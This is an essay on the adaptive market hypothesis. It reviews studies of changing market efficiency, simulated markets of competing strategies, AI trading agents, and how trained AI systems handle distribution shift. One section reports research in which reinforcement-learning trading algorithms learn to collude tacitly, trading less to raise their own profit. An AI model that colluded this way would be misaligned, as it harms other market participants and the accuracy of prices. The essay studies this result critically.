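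Earlier studies of the same countries, which Kulikova and colleagues also review, had very different results. For Russia, Stephen Hall and Giovanni Urga found in 2002 that the market was inefficient at first and took about two and a half years to show signs of efficiency. That would be fast compared with Farmer's estimates. A study of daily data up to 2007 ranked Russia seventeenth out of 20 markets for efficiency, and another found it markedly inefficient between 2002 and 2012. For South Africa, several studies of weekly returns found the market efficient, but one of daily returns from 2005 to 2007 found that price changes were correlated over long periods.

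Part of the disagreement comes from the choice between daily, weekly and monthly returns. Kulikova and colleagues prefer monthly data because tests on daily returns typically find autocorrelation. But traders may compete to exploit a pattern that lasts two days, and monthly returns would hide it. A country's measured efficiency can therefore depend on the frequency of the returns, so showing that it rose or fell requires using the same frequency throughout.

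Noda later applied his measure to cryptocurrencies in *On the Evolution of Cryptocurrency Market Efficiency* (2021). Efficiency varied over time in both Bitcoin and Ethereum. Bitcoin, the older and more heavily traded of the two, was more efficient in most periods, which matches the Tokyo finding that the market with more trading was more efficient. Cryptocurrencies have no dividends or earnings from which to calculate a value, so these results show only how far past returns predict future ones, and a price that is unpredictable from its own past could still have little to do with what the currency is worth.

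### Following trading rules after their discovery

In a 2009 paper on the foreign exchange market, Christopher Neely, Paul Weller and Joshua Ulrich measured the profits of trading rules instead of autocorrelation. They took rules that earlier researchers had tested on currencies and applied them to data from the years after those studies ended. A typical rule buys a currency when its average price over the last few days is above its average over a longer period. Because the earlier researchers had already fixed the rules, Neely and his colleagues couldn't choose them to fit the new data.

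They concluded that the profits of the 1970s and 1980s were real, not the result of testing many rules and keeping the lucky ones. Profits from the best-known rules, which follow moving averages or react to price moves of a set size, had disappeared by the early 1990s. Less familiar and more complicated rules also earned less than before, but probably still earned something. Currency returns are so volatile that average profits are hard to estimate precisely.

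The rules' profits declined in the order one would expect if traders learn the simple rules first, a pattern that a moving window of autocorrelations could not have revealed. This evidence is also stronger than that from the index studies because the prediction could have failed. If the old profits had been luck, they should have vanished as soon as the original samples ended. But the paper, like the research on published predictors of share returns, documents a decline, while Lo's hypothesis also predicts that profits recover.

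### When the reward for risk changes

Efficiency may also appear to vary because the return investors require changes over time, which is a form of the joint hypothesis problem. Suppose investors become frightened and want 10% a year from shares for the next two years instead of 6%. The price has to fall by about 7% today to offer them that return. On average, a bad month is then followed by two good years, although nobody has made a mistake. Poterba and Summers (1988), in *Mean reversion in stock prices*, observed that negative autocorrelation may come from differences between price and value or from changes in risk.

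Ito and colleagues acknowledge that returns in their model are unpredictable only if the market is efficient and investors discount the future at a constant rate. Three of the four periods they identify as inefficient were recessions, when frightened investors are likely to want a higher return. Ito and colleagues nonetheless attribute those periods to sudden changes in behaviour or to irrationality.

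The risk explanation fits some of the evidence much better than the rest. In the example, the 7% fall is followed by an extra return of about 0.3% a month, which is far too small to affect a monthly autocorrelation. The extra return can matter over several years, but Lo's chart and its successors don't measure returns over periods that long.

Changes in the required return are especially unlikely to explain large positive autocorrelations. If they were the only cause of an autocorrelation of 0.3, they would have to account for at least 30% of the variance of monthly returns. Since the S&P's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5.4%, the required return would need a standard deviation of about 3% a month. The required return averages only about 0.5% a month, so investors would often have to hold shares while expecting to lose more than 2% in the coming month. Any rise in the required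 return would also lower the price immediately, which makes positive autocorrelation even harder to explain. Chance, averaging and stale prices are more plausible alternatives to Lo's interpretation of his chart.

The risk explanation is more plausible for trading profits. A currency rule might have earned 5% a year in the 1970s because following it was risky, and less later because that risk had passed. Investors could demand a return of that size for bearing risk without behaving strangely.

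Some tests try to allow for risk directly. The "test for evolving efficiency", which researchers first used on the new stock exchanges of Sofia and Budapest in the 1990s, adds a term for volatility:

*x*ₜ = β₀ₜ + βₜ*x*ₜ₋₁ + δ*h*ₜ + *ε*ₜ.

Here *h*ₜ is the variance forecast for this month from recent returns, and δ is the extra return that investors want for each unit of it. If returns are predictable only because volatile months tend to follow one another and investors want a higher return for holding shares in those months, δ*h*ₜ accounts for the predictability and βₜ should be zero.

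This works if δ is constant. But the first of Lo's five implications was that the reward for risk depends on who is in the market. After a crash drives out cautious or ruined investors, δ may change, and according to Lo that is part of adaptation. Defenders of the risk explanation and of the AMH could therefore agree that the reward for risk rose after 2008, but disagree about whether it rose because the same investors felt differently about risk or because different investors were left. No test on returns alone can distinguish the two explanations.

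### Evidence about who is trading

Nearly all the studies above measure prices and attribute changes in efficiency to events at about the same time, such as a crisis, a bubble or a reform. There are so many such events in a century that almost any rise or fall in measured efficiency will coincide with one. Noda came closer to identifying a cause by comparing trading volume and the total value of listed shares in Tokyo's two sections. But volume doesn't show which strategies traders were using, and the two sections also differed in the size and age of their companies.

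Efficiency could vary without any change in the population of strategies. Computers might make information cheaper for everyone, which would raise efficiency in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. News might also become harder to interpret, so the same traders would take longer to agree on its meaning. To show that changes in the population are responsible, researchers would need to know how much capital each strategy had each month and what happened to prices after those amounts changed.

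The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission publishes some of these data. Its weekly reports give the positions of several groups in futures markets, including producers, dealers and managed funds. The groups are broad, and two funds in the same group may follow opposite strategies. Still, Farmer's formula for what one strategy earns from another depends only on their positions and the market's liquidity, so researchers could estimate a rough version of it for real groups of traders.

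Even with good records of capital, researchers would struggle to tell whether capital changes how predictable prices are or responds to it, because money flows towards patterns that have been profitable. The best evidence would come from capital that left for a reason unrelated to predictability. Khandani and Lo believed that losses on mortgages may have forced a fund to sell shares in August 2007. If a bank's records confirmed such a sale, researchers could compare the shares that the fund traded with similar ones that it didn't.

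Farmer's model, in which trend followers create momentum and value investors create reversals, also predicts the direction of the change. If trend followers leave, momentum should weaken over the period they trade on, and if value investors leave, reversals should weaken. The old pattern should come back when the capital returns. There would be no reason to expect a general rise in investors' fear to affect only the patterns that the departed traders had been exploiting or creating.

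Monthly data provide too few index returns for such a test. To detect a change of 0.1 in autocorrelation at two standard errors, a researcher needs about 800 returns before the change and 800 after it. That is 67 years of monthly data on each side, and the population of traders would change many times in that period. Daily futures prices would supply 800 returns in a little over three years and largely avoid the stale prices that affect share indexes.

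## 2007–2026: how slowly simulated markets approach efficiency

In a simulated market, researchers know exactly how much capital is behind each strategy, which they rarely know in a real market, and they can simulate centuries of trading. They can therefore measure how fast prices become more efficient as money moves from losing strategies to winning ones, and in the best-known simulations this happens very slowly.

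### A coin that responds to the bets

In *A simple evolutionary game with feedback between perception and reality*, Cherkashin, Farmer and Lloyd (2007) model a betting market where the bets affect the event's probability, unlike in the market of traders A and B. Players bet on a coin, and the probability *q* of heads depends on *p*, the fraction of all the money that is on heads. Real bets can make the outcome they back either more or less likely. A jockey on the favourite may secretly back another horse and lose on purpose, so money on the favourite makes it less likely to win. Money invested in a growing company may help it grow further.

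Cherkashin and colleagues measure the game's inefficiency by the profit available to an outsider who knows everyone's strategy and wealth but is too poor to affect the odds. She does best by betting a fraction *q* of her money on heads. If *p* equals *q*, she earns nothing.

In the first case, the coin is always fair, and thousands of players between them hold every possible belief about it. After 100 rounds, *p* is typically off by about 0.05, because the players whose beliefs have been luckiest so far have gained the most wealth. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. The outsider's profit is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls from about 0.5% a round after 100 rounds to 0.05% after 1,000.

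This is much slower than the contest between A and B, in which the loser's share shrank by a constant percentage each round. The difference comes from the number of beliefs. The better the surviving beliefs are, the longer the worse ones take to lose out. B fell behind A by 0.0201 a round, but a player who thinks a fair coin has a 51% chance of heads falls behind a player who has the odds right by only 0.0002 a round, and takes about 3,500 rounds to lose half his wealth relative to that player.

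Feedback slows the process further. Let α be how much *q* rises per unit rise in *p* when both are near one half. If α is 0.5 and the players put 60% of their money on heads, heads comes up about 55% of the time. The players who favour heads are then half as wrong as they would be with a fair coin, so they lose money more slowly. In general, inefficiency falls in proportion to *t*^(−γ), where *t* is the number of rounds. For α between 0 and 1, the theory gives γ = 1 − α.

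| How the coin responds | Predicted γ | γ in simulations | Increase in rounds needed to halve the inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the bets (*q* = 1 − *p*) | 1 | 1.03 | 2 times |
| Not at all | 1 | 0.99 | 2 times |
| With the bets, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 4 times |
| With the bets, α = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 | about 200 times |
| With the bets, α = 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 32 times |
| With the bets, α = 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 5 times |

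The last column uses the simulated values. The approximation behind the theory becomes unreliable when α is close to 1, so the fourth row fits badly.

A market can converge slowly without offering large profits for long. When *p* is 60% and α is 0.5, the outsider's advantage is five percentage points instead of ten, and her profit is about a quarter as large. If *q* always equals *p*, she can never make a profit, so by this measure the game is perfectly efficient from the first round. The coin's final bias is still a matter of luck, because every player's belief has the same chance of becoming dominant and therefore true.

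When α is above 1, the first few tosses largely decide whether the coin ends up always landing heads or always landing tails. Wealth can then be an advantage in itself. When α is 2, a clever player facing an opponent who always bets half on heads can do no better than break even if she owns less than a third of the money. Above a third, she can bias the coin and profit from it, and her return grows with her capital, whereas crowding makes returns shrink as capital grows.

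In Cherkashin and colleagues' model, players never change their beliefs and no new money arrives. A round also represents no fixed length of time, so the exponents describe how the decline slows but not how many years it takes.

### A market with three strategies

Scholl and colleagues (preprint 2020, journal version 2021) set the parameters of their simulated market so that each step is about a day. Investors choose between a bond that pays 1% a year and a stock whose dividends grow by about 1% a year. (The preprint's text gives the growth as 2%, but its table of parameters gives 1%. Growth of 2% would make the stock infinitely valuable at the 2% discount rate.) The price settles each day where demand equals supply.

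The noise traders roughly know the stock's value, but their estimate is distorted by a mood that takes six years to fade by half. The value investors estimate the value from past dividends and often trade with borrowed money. They ignore a slight autocorrelation in dividend growth, which affects the price in a way the trend followers can exploit.

Scholl and colleagues first held each strategy's wealth fixed and measured the average returns at many different mixtures. Near one mixture, all three strategies earn the same:

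| Strategy | Share of wealth | Average annual return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | 43% | 2.05% | 4.07% | 0.50 |
| Value investors | 34% | 2.05% | 6.76% | 0.31 |
| Trend followers | 23% | 2.05% | 4.62% | 0.44 |
| Buying the stock and holding it | – | 2.00% | 9.09% | 0.22 |

The Sharpe ratios do not subtract the risk-free rate. Scholl and colleagues call this mixture the efficient equilibrium, but only loosely, because the strategies differ in risk. A risk-averse investor would choose the noise traders, although they are the least informed. If clients moved their money according to risk as well as return, the equilibrium would shift.

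The simulated market passes the usual statistical test of efficiency, zero autocorrelation in daily returns, only when trend followers have about 40% of the wealth. That is nearly twice their share when all strategies earn equal returns. In Farmer's earlier model trend followers created autocorrelation, but here they remove the autocorrelation that comes from dividends, and removing all of it takes a lot of their capital. The test would therefore show some predictability even when no strategy has an advantage, and would show none only when trend followers have so much wealth that the strategies earn different returns. If real markets are similar, a fall in the autocorrelation that Lo charted need not mean that opportunities for profit have shrunk.

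### Two hundred simulated years

Scholl and colleagues then let each strategy's wealth grow or shrink with its returns. From most starting points, wealth moves on average towards an equilibrium where the strategies earn equal returns, but individual runs hardly follow this path. After 200 simulated years, the shares of wealth were often more than 20% away from the equilibrium, and some were still drifting after more than a century.

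Simulated markets approach efficiency slowly because it takes a very long time to distinguish small differences in performance from luck. Scholl and colleagues apply Farmer's formula for ruling out luck to the difference between two strategies' Sharpe ratios. If an index fund has a ratio of 0.5 and a better strategy has 0.6, the difference of 0.1 takes (2/0.1)² = 400 years to reach two standard deviations.

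That figure depends on how similar the two strategies are, and is exact if their returns have a correlation of 0.5. The wait is 800 years if the returns are uncorrelated and 80 years if their correlation is 0.9. The calculation relies on the same assumptions as Farmer's estimates, but it is more convincing than the simulation it explains because it doesn't depend on the details of the three-strategy market.

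Scholl and colleagues varied how eagerly investors chase returns. They measured this by the reinvestment rate, the percentage by which a strategy's capital changes when it earns 1%. They took 3 as an upper limit for real funds because one study found that a fund that earned 25% attracted another 50% in new money. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 3 only mildly sped up the approach to the long-run spread of wealth, and it widened that spread because investors chase lucky returns as readily as deserved ones. At a rate of 5, one of the funds almost always went bankrupt. More erratic noise traders slowed the approach, as one would expect if luck delays it.

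They also added an investor who follows the Kelly rule, estimating growth and risk from past data. In earlier theory such an investor survives, and in this market he usually did. But a long boom could raise his estimates and lead him to borrow heavily, and a sudden fall could then ruin him.

The simulation contains only three fixed strategies, each with a single fund, and no new strategies can appear. Scholl and colleagues also chose the parameters partly so that each strategy would be profitable in some mixtures of the three, so it isn't surprising that all three can coexist. Vié and Farmer (2023), in *Towards Evology*, describe a successor fitted to data on American mutual funds but report only early results.

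### How each strategy affects the others

To measure these effects, Scholl and colleagues slightly changed one strategy's share of wealth and recorded how everyone's return changed. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the point of equal returns, and the second is for a market dominated by value investors, who hold 55% of the wealth, while noise traders hold 26% and trend followers 19%.

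| Effect on the return of | More noise traders | More value investors | More trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.89 / −0.46 | +0.89 / +0.40 | +0.82 / +0.36 |
| Value investors | +26.6 / +8.94 | −10.6 / −0.77 | +22.4 / −1.89 |
| Trend followers | +11.1 / +6.81 | +15.2 / +6.87 | −19.3 / −9.65 |

If these are annual returns, the −19.3 means that moving another 1% of the market's wealth into trend following lowers trend followers' annual return by about 0.19 percentage points, which is a lot when they earn 2.05%. The numbers on the diagonal are all negative, so every strategy earns lower returns as more wealth follows it. The effect is smallest for noise traders because their trades depend mostly on their mood.

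At the point of equal returns, all the other numbers are positive, so each strategy gains when either of the others grows. This surprised Scholl and colleagues at first. Their explanation is that this market has no opportunities left, so too much money in any one strategy creates an opportunity for the other two. For example, more noise traders push the price further from value, and value investors profit. Part of the effect may arise simply because shares of wealth add up to 100%. If one strategy's share rises and the others' fall to make room, the others become less crowded.

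In the market dominated by value investors, adding trend followers lowers the value investors' return instead of raising it, while adding value investors still raises the trend followers' return. In Farmer's terms, the trend followers now prey on the value investors, although neither strategy's rule has changed.

Scholl and colleagues also determined which strategies profit from which others by removing one strategy at a time and measuring what the others lost. At the point of equal returns, the strategies form a food chain, with noise traders at the bottom, value investors feeding on them, and trend followers at the top. When trend followers hold 80% of the wealth, the chain becomes a circle in which value investors exploit noise traders, trend followers exploit value investors, and noise traders exploit the volatility that trend followers create. In the long run, the market spends most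 of its time either in the food chain or in a circle of this kind.

### Volatility without news

Shifts in wealth among the strategies also explain much of the simulated market's turbulence. The price is calm for most divisions of wealth, but it becomes volatile when trend followers have a lot of money and value investors have little. In one 200-year run, Scholl and colleagues found that the three strategies' wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in daily volatility and 33% of the variation in daily mispricing, the gap between price and value. Both tended to be higher when trend followers had more money and lower when value investors did. The worst episodes came when value investors' wealth dropped sharply while trend followers were still rich.

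These are fits to the same run used to estimate the coefficients, not forecasts. Wealth also changes slowly, so the 50,000 daily observations are far from independent. And causation may go in both directions. Value investors in this market can borrow up to several times their capital, so a violent fall in the price could ruin them as well as result from their absence. Still, regulators could test the idea, because they can obtain the balance sheets of real funds.

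### Whether cheaper AI makes traders more rational

Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, argue that cheap AI should make markets more efficient. As more traders can afford models that find complicated patterns, simpler traders find it harder to profit, and the remaining patterns become more complicated. Grossman and Stiglitz's model leads to a similar conclusion. But cheaper analysis does not add years of data, so it should help most with patterns that recur many times a day and least with a small advantage that takes 400 years to detect.

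Zhang considers what cheaper analysis does to the mix of traders. A share *x* of them are disciplined, and the rest rely on emotion or rules of thumb. In Zhang's main example, their returns are

disciplined: 1 + (1 − *x*) − 0.4, and undisciplined: 1 + 0.6*x*.

Disciplined traders profit from other people's mistakes, so they do best when few traders are disciplined, but discipline lowers their return by 0.4. Undisciplined traders benefit from disciplined ones, who keep prices close to value and are ready to trade. The type with the higher return becomes more common. If 20% of traders are disciplined, they earn 1.4 and the others earn 1.12, so the disciplined share rises. If 60% are disciplined, they earn 1.0 and the others earn 1.36, so the share falls. From any mixed starting point, it settles at 37.5%, where both types earn 1.225.

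In this example, if AI halves the cost of discipline to 0.2, the disciplined share of traders rises to 50%. If AI makes discipline free, the share rises to 62.5%, which still leaves more than a third of traders undisciplined. Undisciplined traders disappear only if discipline costs 0.6 less than the lack of it.

The outcome changes if each type harms the other. Zhang reverses the signs of both effects and moves the cost of 0.4 to the undisciplined traders. The two types again earn the same when 37.5% of traders are disciplined, but this share is now a tipping point. Disciplined traders take over the market if they start at 40% and vanish if they start at 35%. Zhang suggests that AI could cause such a reversal if many traders use similar data and models and therefore trade at the same time, as the hedge funds apparently did in August 2007.

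This is possible, but the model can't show how likely it is, because Zhang chose the signs and sizes of the effects rather than estimating them from data. Each effect also keeps its sign whatever the mixture, whereas in the three-strategy market a sign changed as value investors grew. The model also has no prices, so we can't infer from a larger disciplined share how efficient the market is.

### A market of AI traders

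Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinEvo*, simulate prices as well, and use actual AI systems as traders. Their market has 20 kinds of agent. Some follow fixed rules, some use neural networks to forecast prices, some learn by trial and error, and some ask a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to interpret the news. The agents place orders in a continuous auction, and three forces change each strategy's share of the population:

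change in *x*ₖ = β*x*ₖ(*V*ₖ − average *V*) + μ(*m*ₖ − *x*ₖ) + a random shock.

The first term is selection, where *V*ₖ is an estimate of the strategy's long-term profit. The second, which Zou and colleagues call innovation, pulls the population towards a randomly drawn mixture *m*, as if some traders were experimenting or copying friends. The third stands for disturbances from outside. Zou and colleagues ran each setting 128 times and also tried leaving out one force at a time:

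| Version | Average share of the largest strategy | Changes in the dominant group |
|---|---|---|
| All three forces | 34% | 4 |
| Without selection | 7% | 14 |
| Without innovation | 53% | 1 |
| Without outside disturbances | 38% | 3 |

Without innovation, a few strategies become dominant and stay dominant, much as A's long success left B too poor to correct the price. The equation makes this almost inevitable, because the innovation term is what keeps returning traders to losing strategies, so the table doesn't show that innovation keeps real markets diverse.

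News affected the mix of strategies in less predictable ways. A burst of good news at midday spread traders over more strategies, while bad news concentrated them in those that use a language model. The largest strategy's share averaged 45% with news from the rising market of October 2024 to July 2025, compared with 24% with news from the falling market of 2022. Agents that use a language model ranked well in both periods, though the model's training data may have included how 2022 turned out.

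The profits reported by Zou and colleagues are hard to believe. In a simulation of a single day in July 2025, one forecasting network, TimeMixer, returned 6.738, while most other agents lost money. If these returns are fractions, as the reported drawdowns suggest, TimeMixer earned 674% in a day and many others lost more than half of their capital. One agent has a return of −0.685 but a Sharpe ratio of about 16. Such figures do not show what the strategies would earn in a real market. The simulation did reproduce the frequent extreme returns of real markets, but Zou and colleagues tracked which strategies were dominant rather than how well prices reflected information.

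Studies of trading systems built on language models often do not report explicit trading costs. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 such studies in *Agentic Trading* and found that only 47 did.

### Learning to trade less

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who have private information about an asset and use reinforcement learning, which means they try out actions and repeat the profitable ones. The speculators learned to trade less on their information than they would have under competition. As a result, they earned more, and the price reflected less of what they knew.

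The nine traders in Farmer's example would also have earned more if all of them had traded less, but each would have had an incentive to trade a little more. Dou and colleagues' algorithms limited their trading despite the same incentive, without communicating or being instructed to cooperate.

Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens. In the first, the algorithms learn to hold back as long as the price suggests the others are doing so, and to trade aggressively for a while when it doesn't. This works only if there is little noise trading, because otherwise the algorithms can't tell from the price whether a rival has traded too much. It also requires many investors who pay little attention to information about value.

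The second way is a flaw in how the algorithms learn. Suppose a cautious trade reliably earns 100, while an aggressive one earns 110 on average but varies widely. If the first aggressive trade happens to earn 160, the algorithm tries it again and soon learns the true average. If it happens to earn 60, the algorithm goes back to cautious trades and may never learn the true average. Bad luck has a more lasting effect than good luck, and it mostly affects aggressive trades. When all the speculators have this flaw, they all trade too little. Dou and colleagues report that this can happen even when prices are otherwise highly efficient.

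In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. His objection matters for whether anyone has broken the law, but the price contains less information whatever the behaviour is called.

The result depends more heavily on the closed group of speculators, who play the same game repeatedly until their behaviour settles. In a real market, a newcomer could trade on the information they leave out of the price, and a change in conditions could make what they have learned useless. Dealers may be able to limit competition in a similar way. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Rama Cont and Wei Xiong simulated competing market makers that learn, and the gap between their buying and selling prices stayed above the competitive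 level. This makes trading more expensive for everyone else, including traders who would correct a wrong price.

Even AI traders that compete fully may make the same mistakes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can produce good prices from naive traders only if their errors are independent, and that systems with similar training data or the same model may share errors. Suppose 100 traders each misjudge a share's value by about $10. If their errors are independent, the average judgement is off by about $1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is off by about $4.60, and with a million traders it would still be off by about $4.50.

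## Whether a trained AI system's efficiency is tied to its training environment

A trader can profit from a market's errors only if he can predict them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, applied the same standard to very capable AI systems. In the Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, he calls an agent efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't systematically predict its errors. If an AI system owes its efficiency to training, it might lose that efficiency when its environment changes, as Lo thought markets do.

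### Errors that an observer can't predict

Yudkowsky imagines asking a superintelligence how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. Its estimate wouldn't be exact, but nobody should expect to know beforehand that it will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower the estimate itself. He compares this to the share prices of large companies, where nobody can reliably predict a 10% move a month ahead.

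Yudkowsky calls this epistemic efficiency because it concerns estimates. An agent's actions are instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer, if the observer can't think of a plan that would serve the agent's goals better. He sees no counterpart to instrumental efficiency in markets, since a price is an estimate, not a choice between plans.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine from 1985, which might have an obvious habit such as moving its queen too often, with one from 2015. An ordinary player who sees the 2015 engine make a strange move should assume that he has missed something. But with help from a stronger engine, he might find that the move was a mistake. Whether an engine is efficient therefore depends on the observer, just as a share price can be efficient relative to a private investor but not to a fund with better data.

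Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be efficient because it could think of anything its critics can think of. In a comment under the entry, a reader gives a short proof that a superintelligence would have no bias that people could predict, because it would correct any bias it knew about and, by definition, it predicts its own remaining errors better than people can. But this definition assumes better predictions in every environment, so it doesn't help to decide whether a particular system that predicts well in its training environment would also predict well elsewhere.

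Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that few arguments about advanced AI depend on efficiency, because a system can be valuable or dangerous even if people are still better at some things. By the same reasoning, a system that loses its efficiency may still be very capable. For example, a chess engine with one weakness is inefficient relative to everyone who knows about that weakness, but it still beats nearly all of them.

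### What counts as a change of environment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes several forms. In label shift, some answers become more common, as when more of a clinic's patients have flu in winter but the symptoms of flu stay the same. In concept shift, the relationship between the evidence and the answer changes, as when a new virus starts to cause the symptoms that used to mean flu. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives new dialects, laws, software tools and styles of prompt as examples of shift for language models.

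An agent that acts on its environment can face more kinds of change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five processes that can change. For a warehouse robot, they might change as follows:

- **Initial state:** the robot starts work from a different loading dock.
- **Observation:** a new camera shows the same shelves less clearly.
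- **Implementation of the policy:** engineers round off the numbers in the robot's program so that it runs on a cheaper chip, and it now sometimes chooses differently.
- **Transitions:** the floor is wet, so the same braking carries the robot further.
- **Reward:** the operators start to deduct points for breakages.

Under this definition, a scene can look different at every moment without any shift. If obstacles move one cell per step by a fixed rule, the robot sees something new each time, but the process stays the same. A shift occurs if the obstacles start to move two cells per step.

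A real shift in the environment can also go unnoticed. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera is now mirrored, so the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. Someone monitoring only the camera images would notice nothing until the agent moved and the picture moved in the wrong direction.

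### A worse score without a predictable error

Even when a shift makes a model less accurate, the model may still be efficient relative to a given observer. Suppose an agent forecasts an event that happens 70% of the time, and it always gives a probability of 70%. A common way to score such forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true rate is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected squared error is

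*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the true rate is known. The second is the extra loss from using the wrong rate. Suppose the rate falls to 50% and the agent continues to say 70%.

| Forecast | Expected squared error when the rate is 70% | Expected squared error when the rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: 70% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Observer: 20% | 0.46 | 0.34 |
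| Average of the two: 45% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| True rate | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The agent's error rises by 0.08, but half of that rise occurs because an event with a 50% chance of happening is harder to predict than one with a 70% chance. An observer who always predicts 20% still has a larger error than the agent.

He could still improve on the agent's forecast by averaging it with his own, which would reduce the error to about 0.25. Before the change, the same averaging would have raised the error from 0.21 to 0.27. So the agent is inefficient relative to him only if he can tell in advance which adjustment will help. Suspecting that the rate has fallen isn't enough, because if it had fallen only to 65%, lowering the forecast to 50% would increase the error.

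Someone who keeps a record of outcomes could find out whether an event still happens 70% of the time. If it now happens half the time, its recorded frequency will typically be two standard errors below 70% after about 21 cases. If the rate has fallen only to 65%, this takes about 340 cases. By then, an agent that ignores outcomes will be inefficient relative to anyone who has kept count. An agent that sees the same record and can learn from it may correct its forecast just as early.

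### The argument from markets

Lo's reasoning about markets suggests a similar argument about trained AI systems:

1. Training keeps behaviour that scores well in the training environment.
2. Nothing in training selects directly for good behaviour in other environments.
3. When the environment changes, the system may therefore start to make errors that an observer can predict.
4. Those errors disappear only after further selection in the new environment.

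The argument relies on the following comparison.

| In a market | In a trained AI system |
|---|---|
| Strategies | Learned behaviours |
| Profit | Reward, or the score on training examples |
| New entrants | Exploration, in which the system tries unfamiliar actions |
| Capital moving to profitable strategies | Training, and retraining after a change |

The argument is right that efficiency may be lost when the environment changes, but it doesn't show that it must be. A behaviour that scores well in training may also work elsewhere. A model that learns to add up invoices from 2020 will also add up invoices from 2030 correctly, although nobody selected it for that. Some trading strategies are just as general. Buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive works under almost any law or technology, as long as the trader can do both.

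A strategy's profit falls as more traders use it, but in ordinary training a correct answer earns the same reward however often the model gives it. A model in a stable environment therefore doesn't make good behaviour less rewarding by repeating it. Systems that compete with one another, such as AI traders, are exceptions because their rewards depend on what the others have learned.

### Selection that stops when training stops

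The betting market readjusted slowly after the truth changed, but it did so without anyone deciding that it should. Developers often train a model and then freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so its later mistakes no longer change them. Unless the model can adapt in some other way, it will keep making the same mistakes for as long as people use it.

The system then recovers only if developers notice the problem, collect new data and decide that retraining is worth the cost. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats robustness as something developers should monitor continuously and can't establish with a single benchmark score.

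Retraining also differs from a movement of capital. Trader B had to grow rich before his belief could affect the price, but developers who have examples with correct answers can train the model on those answers directly, even if it has never given one. A system that learns by trial and error is closer to the market, because it can be rewarded only for actions it tries. If it chooses the right action once in a million attempts, its first reward may take a long time to come. Exploration introduces untried actions much as new entrants bring new strategies to a market, so a system that has stopped exploring resembles a market that nobody can enter.

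### Adapting with fixed weights

Fixed weights don't imply fixed behaviour, because a model's output also depends on its context, the text or data it reads before it responds. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, review systems that use this to learn from experience. They write the probability that a system takes action *a* as

π_θ(*a* | *o*, *C*),

where *o* is what it observes now, *C* is the context and θ is the set of weights. As the system acts, the results enter *C* and can change its next action while θ stays the same.

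*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Each sequence had 30 examples from a simple linear rule that changed once, at a point the model usually wasn't given. The model's error jumped at the change and then fell again without retraining.

Its predictions were close to those of an ideal statistician who considers every possible change point *k*. She works out the prediction *m*ₖ that would be best if the rule had changed at *k*, and then averages:

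prediction = Σ αₖ*m*ₖ,

where αₖ is the probability she gives to *k* after seeing the data. This has the same form as the price in the betting market, with change points in place of traders and probabilities in place of wealth. Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate this calculation. If their trained models do something similar, a process much like selection continues inside them while their weights stay fixed.

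Readiness for a change has a drawback, as did the wealth floor that protected B in the betting market. Models that didn't know when the change would come were less accurate before it than a model that did, because they had to allow for the possibility that the rule had already changed.

But every sequence these models were trained on contained a change in the rule, somewhere between the tenth and twentieth examples, and the test put the change at the twelfth. Training had selected for the ability to adapt to this kind of change, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle a rule that changed five times or stopped being linear.

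In theory, too, a trained system's performance in new environments depends on its training data. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer can keep its total regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best action, to the order of *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds if the rewards don't change too much overall. The average regret per round then halves each time the number of rounds grows eightfold. For this to hold in new changing environments, the training data must be varied enough and the model large enough.

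Qin, Jiang and Zhu's *Learning to Adapt* (2026) shows that some transformers can learn to give recent data more weight when the quantity they predict drifts. The best weighting depends on how fast that quantity drifts. A model that learned to discount old data slowly will lag behind a fast change, and one that learned to discount it quickly will lose useful information when little is changing.

Context can also mislead. Suppose an AI shopping assistant has noted that a store accepts returns for 30 days. If the store cuts this to 14 days, the note causes mistakes, but it becomes correct again if the store restores the 30-day limit in December. Run and Ding argue that a system in a changing environment has to judge which parts of its record still apply, and that deleting everything old would lose information that becomes useful again when earlier conditions return. Lo expected trading strategies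 to regain their value in the same way, though the assistant needs no retraining to use its old note again.

So a system adapts without retraining to the kinds of change its training prepared it for, but it may lose its efficiency when other kinds occur. This weaker version of the claim holds, though it is too strong to say that errors disappear only after further selection.

### Training in many environments

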